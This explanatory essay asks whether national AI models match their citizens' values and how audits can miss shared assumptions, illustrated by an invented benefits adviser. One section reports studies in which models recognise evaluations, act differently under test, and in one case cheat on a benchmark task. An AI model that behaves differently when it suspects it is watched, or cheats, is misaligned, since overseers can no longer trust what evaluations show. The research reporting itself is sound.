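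The researchers scored the answers on six cultural dimensions defined by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. One, power distance, is the degree to which people accept unequal power. A model whose answers support banning unpaid internships scores lower on power distance than one whose answers don't. On all six dimensions, the American models differed from the Chinese ones in the same direction as Americans differ from Chinese people in Hofstede's measurements.

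That result is weaker than it sounds, because the comparison includes only statements on which the two groups of models gave different answers. The groups were therefore bound to come out far apart, and only the direction of the difference is informative. With all the relevant statements included and each model answering in its own country's main language, the national pattern mostly disappears. These are the scores for power distance, on a scale from −2 to +2:

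| Model | Country | Power distance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | United States | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | −0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | United States | −0.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 | China | −0.04 |

The American and Chinese scores overlap like this on five of the six dimensions. DeepSeek also scored lower on acceptance of hierarchy in Chinese than in English (−0.43 against −0.22), although Hofstede measured much higher acceptance of hierarchy in China than in America. Negru and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek and Qwen may represent different sides of a varied culture, or that DeepSeek's developers had international users in mind. The first explanation is hard to test because almost any score could then count as Chinese.

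The scoring is a further complication because the same four models decided which dimensions a statement was relevant to and what agreeing with it would mean. Four people checked a sample and largely accepted the models' choice of dimensions, but no Chinese speaker checked the machine translations of the prompts and statements.

### Why other researchers find little difference

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, found nearly the opposite. They asked 10 models survey questions about values in 11 languages and got very similar answers whatever the model's country of origin. Most answers were fairly neutral, but those on subjects such as social tolerance were progressive.

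Both findings can be true, because the researchers gave models different tasks and compared the results in different ways. Governments have firm positions on political figures, and texts about them differ sharply between languages. A Chinese developer also has legal reasons to care how a model describes a dissident. Hardly any government has a rule about whether people should trust their neighbours, so developers in different countries may accept similar, cautious answers.

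The language of the prompts also matters. The sharpest contrast in the study of political figures is between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English, so it combines the effects of language and developer. Negru and colleagues' main comparison also combines the two. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn varied the language for every model, which makes it easier to see what the models have in common.

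Another reason is how the study of political figures compared regions. It first subtracted the average rating for each type of figure and the average rating for each region, so only the differences remained. Suppose models everywhere describe human rights campaigners favourably, and Chinese models do so a little less. After the subtraction, the Chinese models have a negative score for such campaigners, although their descriptions are still positive. Someone who compares the original answers will instead notice that the descriptions are similar.

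None of this settles whether models resemble their countries' citizens. In the invented country, the state laboratory's engineers might mostly be young graduates from the capital who think the woman should keep her job. If the benefits adviser encourages her to keep it, its advice matches its makers' views but not those of the 55 percent of the public who believe she should look after her father herself. The study of political figures didn't survey citizens in any country, so it can't show whether Chinese models' coolness towards Hong Kong activists matches Chinese public opinion.

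### Does speaking the language help?

Many national programmes hope that a model with a better command of the national language will also have a better grasp of national values. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested that link in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, using three sizes of Google's Gemma and three generations of OpenAI's models. All six models were American, so the study addresses this hope without testing home-built models.

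The researchers asked a model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write down their replies. The prompt didn't name a country, so only its language suggested where the people might live. Another model classified each reply as for or against. The researchers then checked whether the topics the imaginary people supported most were also the most popular in real surveys. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model ranked the topics exactly as the public did, and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated.

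Gemma models with better language skills matched local opinion better in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, this was true only in English. Their language skill made no clear difference in Danish or Portuguese, and in Dutch, the more skilled models matched the public less well. The best correlations were only about 0.4. Five of the six models were closer to American opinion than to local opinion in Dutch, compared with three in Danish and none in Portuguese.

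Rystrøm and colleagues suspect that a model that barely understands Danish can't represent Danish opinion, so early improvements help, but that other things matter more once it is fluent. Three models in each family are too few to confirm this. The best predictor of a good match was whether a model gave similar answers when the researchers repeated a question. This is partly statistical, since random variation in the answers weakens any correlation with real opinion.

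The finding suggests that a national developer can't treat a model's fluency as evidence that it reflects citizens' values. Typhoon's better Thai and slightly worse cultural fit support this, though only two people judged them.

### Comparing models with citizens

A direct test has to compare both home-built and foreign models with what a country's people say. KorNAT, the South Korean test, did this, and the home-built HyperCLOVA X beat Google's PaLM-2 under only one of the three scoring rules.

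Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, compared three models: Bielik from Poland, Gemma 3 from the United States and Qwen3 from China. They described a person to each model by country, sex, age group and education, then asked it to rate how important God was in that person's life, from 1 to 10. They asked this 100 times for each of 63 such groups and compared the answers with those of real members of each group in the World Values Survey. Because Poland was missing from the survey's latest wave, they used Slovakia instead.

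People in the three countries answer this question very differently. In China, 52 percent answer 1, and the average is 2.8. The average is 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the United States, where 39 percent answer 10. The table shows the average earth mover's distance between each model's answers and the people's. A distance of 0 means the two distributions are identical, and 1 means they are at opposite ends of the scale.

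| Model | China | Slovakia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma 3 (United States) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3 (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

Comparing each model's results across nationalities, Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that no model favours its home country. Bielik and Gemma both came closest to the Chinese, while Qwen was further from the Chinese than from anyone else because it gave high answers on their behalf. The researchers think the people who rated answers during Qwen's post-training may have considered it safer to be respectful about God. That is possible, but the researchers didn't test a version of Qwen from before post-training. The behaviour of ALLaM, the Saudi model that refuses sensitive questions far more often than harmless ones, is also hard to predict from where its developers work.

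A government choosing a model wants to know which one best fits its own people, so it would read down the columns instead. Bielik, the Central European model, does best in Slovakia, but it also beats Qwen in China and, very narrowly, Gemma in the United States. Its success in Slovakia is therefore more likely due to being the best of the three at this task than to being Polish.

One question about religion is weak evidence for this. The models also differ in size: Qwen has 4 billion weights, and the others have 11 and 12 billion. The results for Gemma are also inconsistent. According to the paper, it answered 7 for nearly every group regardless of country. That would put it well over 0.4 away from the Chinese public, whose average is 2.8, but the reported distance is 0.199, so either the description or the number must be wrong.

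The test also measures only how well a model imitates other people, not what it would tell the woman about her father.

### Can developers repair a mismatch?

If a model doesn't fit a country's people, developers can try to correct it with survey data, which takes little computing. Czolgowski and Iyasele picked the five groups that Bielik imitated worst, all American, and the five that Qwen imitated worst, all Chinese. They fine-tuned each model on the most common answers its five groups had given to other survey questions, about 1,000 to 1,200 examples in all. They left out every question about religion, so that any improvement on the question about God would suggest the model had learned something more general about these people. They trained only a small LoRA add-on, and neither model took more than 14 minutes on a single processor.

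Bielik's answers moved closer to those of all five groups, by 16.8 percent on average. Its distance from American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education fell from 0.365 to 0.289. But Bielik had mostly learned to give higher answers for everyone. This happened to help with Slovaks, who are also fairly religious, and its distance from them fell by 10.4 percent, while its distance from the Chinese groups rose by 50.2 percent. Afterwards the five groups that Bielik imitated worst were all Chinese, and its average distance across all 63 groups was slightly greater than before.

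For the developers of a national model such as Poland's Bielik, the results for other Americans are more relevant than the result for elderly Chinese people, because they show how training on some citizens affects the rest. Of the 12 American groups that were not in the training data, the model moved closer to six and further from six, and its average distance from them rose by 6.3 percent. So correcting a model for some citizens may not help others, and may even make it match them less well.

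The repair failed with Qwen. Its distance from four of the five Chinese groups increased and its distance from the fifth hardly changed, for an average rise of 13.9 percent. Five groups are too few to rule out chance after correcting for the number of tests. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that the model was too small or its earlier post-training too strong, but Qwen also started with the worst mismatch, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

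### What closer alignment costs

In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) found that fine-tuning has another drawback: models lose most of the variety in their answers. They trained six small open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and Mistral on World Values Survey answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries. They then gave the models descriptions of other survey participants, including country, age, social class and marital status, and asked the models to answer 31 questions as those people would.

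The alignment score gives a model full marks for matching the real person's answer and, on questions with an ordered scale, part marks for a near miss. The researchers used the same formula to measure diversity, comparing the model's answers for people from different countries. If the model answers 1 for a Nigerian and 2 for an Australian on a four-point scale, the difference is 1/3. They multiplied both scores by 100.

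| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity score | 17.5 to 31.2 | 0.5 to 10.6 | 37.9 |
| Different options used per question | 2.1 to 2.7 | 1.1 to 1.7 | 3.6 |
| Answers that match the most popular human choice | 39 to 42% | 46 to 58% | 50% |

Fine-tuning improved alignment in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. But the models' answers already varied less than real people's, and fine-tuning removed most of the variety they had. One version of Google's Gemma 2 ended up with a diversity score of 0.5, meaning it gave almost the same answers for everyone from Nigeria to New Zealand. Most of the fine-tuned models also chose the most popular answer more often than people do.

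The models did not always choose the majority's answer. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8 percent of survey respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all of the fine-tuned models chose "do not trust very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues explain this as the models falling back on a middle option that is close to most people's answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because always choosing "trust somewhat" would have scored higher under their own scoring rule.

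Even the alignment score fell for some people. For one type of Nigerian respondent, a Qwen model's score fell from 51.5 to 37.6, and the match got worse in every model family.

The diversity score measures differences between countries, which a developer training a model for one country has no need to preserve. The small number of options used per question is a bigger concern, because a model that gives barely more than one answer to a question, whoever it is imitating, can't reproduce the disagreements within any country. It is not yet known whether larger models, or models trained by other methods such as scoring pairs of answers, would lose as much variety. Zhang and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models relied on a largely different set of internal units when answering, usually keeping less than 10 percent of the original set. They think training squeezes cultural information into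 a narrower space, but they don't claim to have proved that this is the cause.

Telling a model which culture to represent, without changing its weights, doesn't avoid the problem either. Yao and colleagues found that such instructions improved models' match with the four Asian communities they studied, but that the imitations still varied less than real people and reflected some groups more than others.

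Neither attempt at repair depended on where a model came from. The researchers fine-tuned Polish, Chinese, American and French models in the same way, so a country could apply these methods to any model whose weights are public. It would get the same side effects, partly because of how alignment is scored. In the invented country, people disagree about whether children must care for their parents themselves: 40 percent answer 5, 15 percent 4, 5 percent 3, 10 percent 2 and 30 percent 1. If a model knew nothing else about the people it was imitating and gave each answer as often as the public does, its expected alignment score under Zhang and colleagues' rule would be 53 out of 100. If it always answered 4, it would score 61. A developer who went by that score alone would choose the second model for the benefits office, and it would tell every daughter who wrote in that she should probably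 look after her father herself.

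## Can a society's auditors find assumptions they share with the model?

Auditors find mismatches by comparing a model's answers with what people think, so they can't find an assumption that both share this way. Suppose nearly everyone in the invented country assumes that a daughter will wash and feed a father who needs it, and the benefits adviser has learned the same assumption from the country's texts. When a daughter writes in, the adviser discusses whether she should give up her job, but when a son describes the same situation, it discusses how he could arrange some help. The auditors grew up in the same country, so both replies look sensible to them. The adviser also gets an excellent score against the survey, which asked only about "adult children" and so can't separate sons from daughters.

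Adding a question to the poll wouldn't necessarily expose a shared assumption. If the pollsters asked whether daughters should do the caring and 90 percent agreed, a model that agreed would score well on that question too. This is the hardest objection for supporters of a domestic audit to answer, because the same sort of people can't resolve it by working more carefully.

### Why careful methods miss shared values

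Philosophers of science met this problem in an older dispute over why biologists and social scientists published so much work biased against women. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, argues that researchers' carelessness in applying their own methods explains only part of the bias. Scientists catch one another's prejudices by comparing results and criticising each other, which exposes only the values on which the accepted critics differ. If a whole profession shares a belief, these checks will expose it only by luck.

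Harding adds that strict methods apply mainly to testing ideas already put forward. They don't govern which problems seem worth studying or which concepts researchers use to describe them. A value audit has the same weakness, because auditors use random samples, margins of error and the earth mover's distance only after someone has written the questions.

Her main example fits the benefits adviser. The sociologist Dorothy Smith observed that women do most of the work of looking after bodies, including those of children, the sick and the old, and that this frees men in powerful positions for abstract work. The better women do it, the more the men who benefit see it as part of nature rather than as work. An auditor who sees it that way won't write a survey question about it.

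Harding's remedy, which she calls strong objectivity, is to study the researchers and their society as critically as the thing they are researching, and to take the first questions from the lives of people whom that society has marginalised. The benefits office would start with what carers do all day, then ask why most of them are women and what the adviser tells them. Harding doesn't claim that marginalised people are always right, or that only they can do this work. She credits several men with doing it, including John Stuart Mill.

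It is easy in hindsight to find assumptions that whole professions once shared, but those cases don't show how often people at the margins would have caught them, which weakens Harding's argument. She also holds that values that advance democracy have led to less distorted beliefs than other values have. An auditor in a country that doesn't share those values could dismiss this claim as one more foreign assumption.

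In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, Longino argues that data support a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions. For example, close agreement between a model and a survey is evidence of shared values only if the survey covers the values that matter. Longino wants people with different points of view to criticise such assumptions, under four conditions: there are public places for criticism, the community changes its beliefs in response, everyone can appeal to publicly recognised standards, and no one's view prevails through power or the exclusion of dissenters.

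These conditions are useful for judging audits. China's inspectors must keep much of what they learn secret, so their test does badly on the first condition. The Apertus developers published enough for anyone to criticise their charter, but there is no sign yet that they have revised it in response. Longino accepts that even a community that met all four conditions would keep some background assumptions, but she expects criticism to stop any assumption from dominating merely because it is common or invisible.

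### Preferences that adapt to bad conditions

The public's answers can also be misleading, because people adjust what they want to what they can get. Elster named this adaptive preference formation in *Sour grapes* (1983, reissued 2016). The title refers to the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox stopped wanting the grapes because it couldn't have them, so its preference is a poor justification for keeping them from it.

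Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, retells an example from the economist Amartya Sen. In 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine, a public health institute surveyed people near Calcutta. It found that 45.6 percent of widowers but only 2.5 percent of widows called their health ill or indifferent, although widows tended to be worse off in both health and nutrition. A model that described the widows as content with their health would have matched that survey very well.

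Elster counts only people who first wanted something and then gave it up, while Sen also counts people who never wanted it because they had always lived without it. The second case is probably more common in the invented country. If the state introduced home help only two years ago, many of the 55 percent who think children must provide the care themselves formed that opinion when there was no one else to do it.

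Nussbaum thinks Elster's account condemns too much. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and there was nothing wrong with giving that up. Her case differs from that of a malnourished woman who doesn't think of herself as malnourished, because people have a right to adequate food but not to a career in opera. Telling harmful adaptation from ordinary good sense therefore requires some account of what people are entitled to, which is awkward for an auditor whose job was only to compare a model with public opinion.

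Auditors can also easily see adaptation where there is none. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Ingrid Robeyns relays three warnings from the philosopher Serene Khader, all of which could apply to the benefits office. An auditor might blame a daughter's upbringing when she stays at home because the nearest home helper is 60 kilometres away. The auditor might overlook that she weighed her wages against her father's last years and chose him, or might fail to recognise a good life in a household of three generations. Robeyns thinks adaptation is real but also cites a review from development studies that found only limited evidence for it. One check is to compare groups, such as classes, castes or sexes. If aspirations differ systematically with past disadvantage, as one analysis of British 16-year-olds found for staying on in education, that is a reason to look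 closer.

### When a shared assumption is simply a value

Supporters of home-built models have a good reply to much of this. The aim was to align the model with the country's citizens, so if it reflects a belief they hold, it is aligned, and an auditor who calls that belief a blind spot is just disagreeing with the public. Suppose everyone in the invented country expects officials to begin letters by asking how the reader's parents are. A Dutch auditor might find this intrusive, but marking the adviser down for it would be absurd.

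The reply shows that critics who began by doubting that a model *can* match a people's values are now asking whether it *should* match all of them. An assumption that the model and the public actually share is not a counterexample to the claim that alignment is possible.

How far the reply justifies the adviser's behaviour depends on the assumption. It fails for beliefs about facts. If the public and the adviser both assume that sons are incapable of washing a father, they are both wrong, even though they agree. For values, the obvious people to ask are those they burden. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adapted preferences are perfectly rational, and that the person's own appraisal of a preference shows whether it is one of them. If a daughter knows about home help, could get it, and has thought about why she feels obliged, but still wants to look after her father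 herself, the adviser ought to respect that value.

Experience of the alternative is better evidence than reflection alone. Nussbaum met women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable clean water. They had not thought of their conditions as unhealthy before a government programme came to the village. Afterwards they petitioned the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and they would not have chosen to go back. The benefits office could likewise ask families who have had home help for a year whether they would return to managing without it. Such evidence isn't conclusive, since people also get used to comforts and tend to value a thing more once they have it. But if most of the daughters would gladly go back, the auditors should probably leave the assumption as it is.

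The reply also does not change the minimum rights people have. If the law entitles sons and daughters to the same help, the adviser should tell both about it, even if no daughter in the country expects to be told.

### What a clean result proves

Besides shared assumptions, an audit can miss ordinary differences between the model and the public. How many it might miss can be partly calculated.

Suppose auditors draw 300 letters at random from last year's post, read the adviser's replies and find none that diverge from what the public and the law would want. If a share p of all replies diverged, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 0.05 when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99 percent. So if 1 percent or more of all replies diverged, the auditors would find no divergence in their sample less than one time in twenty. By the rule of three, when n sampled replies show no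 divergence, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is about 3/n. To get the limit down to 0.1 percent, the auditors would have to read about 3,000 replies and find no divergence.

An error rate just under 1 percent is good for a public office, but an office that answers 200,000 letters a year could still send nearly 2,000 bad replies, and these may be concentrated on one group. A type of letter that makes up half a percent of the post has a 22 percent chance of not appearing in the sample at all.

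The limit applies only to the kinds of questions sampled. Last year's letters include none from refugees who arrive this year, or from people who never wrote because they didn't know they could claim. Most value audits don't establish even this limit, because researchers pick questions by hand from existing surveys instead of drawing them at random from the questions people ask.

The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise a divergence when they see one. If they recognise only a fraction d of them, the limit becomes roughly 3/(n × d):

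| Share of divergences the auditors recognise | Upper limit after 300 clean replies |
|---|---|
| All | about 1% |
| Half | about 2% |
| One in ten | about 10% |
| None | no limit |

Auditors who share the model's blind spot are in the last row. An auditor who sees nothing odd in giving daughters and sons different advice will miss it in every reply, so reading 3,000 replies instead of 300 won't help.

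Two models can also pass the same test and then behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed this for several kinds of machine learning in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The models did equally well on the usual test, but their performance diverged under new conditions. For example, models that detect eye disease from photographs differed more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data. They call this "underspecification" because the test didn't specify enough to determine which model the training would produce.

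The benefits office could have this problem if nearly all its test letters came from daughters. Two versions of the adviser might get the same score even though only one treats sons and daughters alike. A developer who chose between them by score would be choosing at random without realizing it.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently because it has detected that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that examines new models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) warns that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

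In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) checked whether six models respected warnings they came across during long tasks, once in a safety test and once in comparable real work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They did worse even though they mentioned being evaluated more often there, in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of the test cases compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real ones.

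Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but its guess about the test's purpose did. When models correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3 percent of the time. When they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, they succeeded 22.8 percent of the time, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. Telling models the right purpose also raised the success rate, and telling them the wrong one lowered it, so the link is more than a correlation. However, the test cases only approximately matched real ones.

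A small experiment on a newer model seems to contradict this, but its prompt came close to giving away the purpose of the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task in which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated, telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". The cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while that of the previous version hardly changed. peralice calls the result very tentative.

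None of these experiments measured a model's fit with a nation's values, but value audits look especially exposed to the problem. A question about God with a scale from 1 to 10 is easy to recognize as a test, and its purpose is easy to guess. A model that took it for a test of neutrality would pick the middle of the scale, and one that took it for a test of local knowledge would guess the national average. The auditor couldn't learn from either answer how the model replies to a real user, such as a worried daughter.

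The benefits office's best precaution is to audit replies the adviser has already sent, with names removed. The adviser wrote them to real applicants, so it had less reason to suspect a test, although the figures for real use show that models sometimes suspect one anyway. Feeding old letters to a new model is less safe. Infobae reports that OpenAI has warned that models can spot a simulation built from real conversations if the simulated responses from their software tools are inconsistent.

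### How much of the objection survives

A model could learn a people's values from texts full of those values. Critics of national models sometimes argue that no model can match a people's values because no data are free of values. This follows only if the values in the data always differ from the people's and nobody can correct the difference. Researchers can test this for particular models and publics. So far, they have found better and worse matches, and corrections that work for some groups and fail for others.

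The strong version would also rule out foreign models and human officials. Foreign developers train on value-laden data too, so that argument gives a government no reason to buy abroad. Human officials learned their values from parents, schools and newspapers, which were no more neutral than web pages. If learning from value-laden sources prevented a model from matching the public's values, it would also prevent a benefits clerk from serving them.

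A single model is worse than the clerks in one respect, because it brings the same assumption to every reply. The office might have 400 clerks with different upbringings, so an applicant who gets nowhere with one may have better luck with another. This is a good reason to watch the model more closely than any one clerk, but it doesn't show that the model can't match the public.

A weaker version of the objection is much more defensible. After any audit, the model and the public may still differ in ways nobody knows about. This follows from the arithmetic alone, since no finite sample can bring the limit down to zero, and underspecification and models' ability to detect likely tests make the problem worse. Developers describe a similar problem with safety. In a post quoted by РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, OpenAI says it wants to know how models will behave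 "across far more situations than we can ever test". The weaker objection applies equally to a model from abroad, and a home-built model could still be the best one available. But it does mean that no audit can certify, without qualification, that a model shares the nation's values.

### What could reveal a shared assumption

A domestic panel drawn by lot can't help here, so the search for blind spots has to bring in something from outside the consensus.

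Foreign auditors are the obvious choice for finding these shared assumptions. Someone from a country where sons do half the caring would notice within a few letters that the adviser never suggests this arrangement. Foreign auditors will also flag harmless customs and misread people's circumstances, in the ways Khader describes, so their findings should go to citizens as questions rather than as marks against the model. They can't help with assumptions that are common everywhere, which may well include assumptions about who does the caring. Governments have begun to cooperate on testing AI. AISI announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 to share research findings, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement in June. Both concern AI safety and evaluation in general, but two countries could use a similar arrangement to read each other's value audits.

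Auditors from minorities and disadvantaged groups know the country better than foreigners do. In *Why Standpoint Matters*, Wylie (2003) describes the central idea of standpoint theory, that people whom a society subordinates may know some things better than the privileged do, because of what they experience and how they understand it. A home helper, for example, knows which relatives turn up. But simply asking the worst-off how they are can mislead auditors. The widows near Calcutta complained the least in 1944, and weighing them would have revealed more than polling them. Auditors can allow for both points by starting from people's lives, as Harding recommends, without treating their first answers as final. Giving disadvantaged people a seat on the committee isn't enough either, because Longino's conditions require the other members to change their minds when the criticism is good.

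If the training data are open, anyone can count how often texts mention sons who care for a parent. The count takes little effort and is hard to dispute, but only someone who already suspects that sons are missing would think to do it. Traits can also pass from one model to another through data in which no reader would spot them.

Auditors need less imagination if they compare the adviser with models built elsewhere. The office can send the same 300 letters to models from several countries and read only the cases where the advice differs. If one of those models suggests that the brother could help and the adviser never does, the auditors have found their assumption without having to think of it themselves. The comparison can't show which model is right. It also reveals nothing when all the models agree, which may happen often, since Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that models of different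 origins gave very similar answers to survey questions.

Complaints and appeals bring in cases that no auditor would have sampled, and they concern replies the adviser wrote in ordinary use, when there was no test for it to detect. But people complain only when they think they have been wronged. Nussbaum describes Jayamma, an Indian labourer at a brick kiln where women were paid less than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion. She didn't protest, because that was how things were. An office that took few complaints as a sign of success would have rated the kiln highly. In Andhra Pradesh, the women began to complain after the government programme told them what they could expect. The benefits office could therefore enclose a plain list of entitlements, written by people, with every reply, and treat a rise in complaints as a sign that the list is working. It could also review a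 random sample of cases in which the applicant got nothing and didn't appeal.

Outsiders can examine the audit as well as the model. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, agreed in November 2026, in which the research organisation's staff will work inside OpenAI and review the scope and quality of its internal alignment tests. Those tests deal with deception and similar behaviour. A similar review of a value audit would let outsiders see how the auditors chose their questions and which ones they rejected, since Harding's argument suggests that shared values have most of their effect at this stage.

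Nobody seems to have measured how many shared assumptions any of these remedies catches. A state could get a rough estimate by planting some. Its laboratory would train 20 versions of the adviser, each with a different hidden assumption, and give them to two teams of auditors, one entirely domestic and one that includes foreigners and home helpers. If the first team found three and the second found twelve, the state would know roughly how much the outsiders had added, and could estimate d, the share of divergences that each team recognises. The estimate would be too high, because the test would include only assumptions that somebody in the laboratory had thought of.
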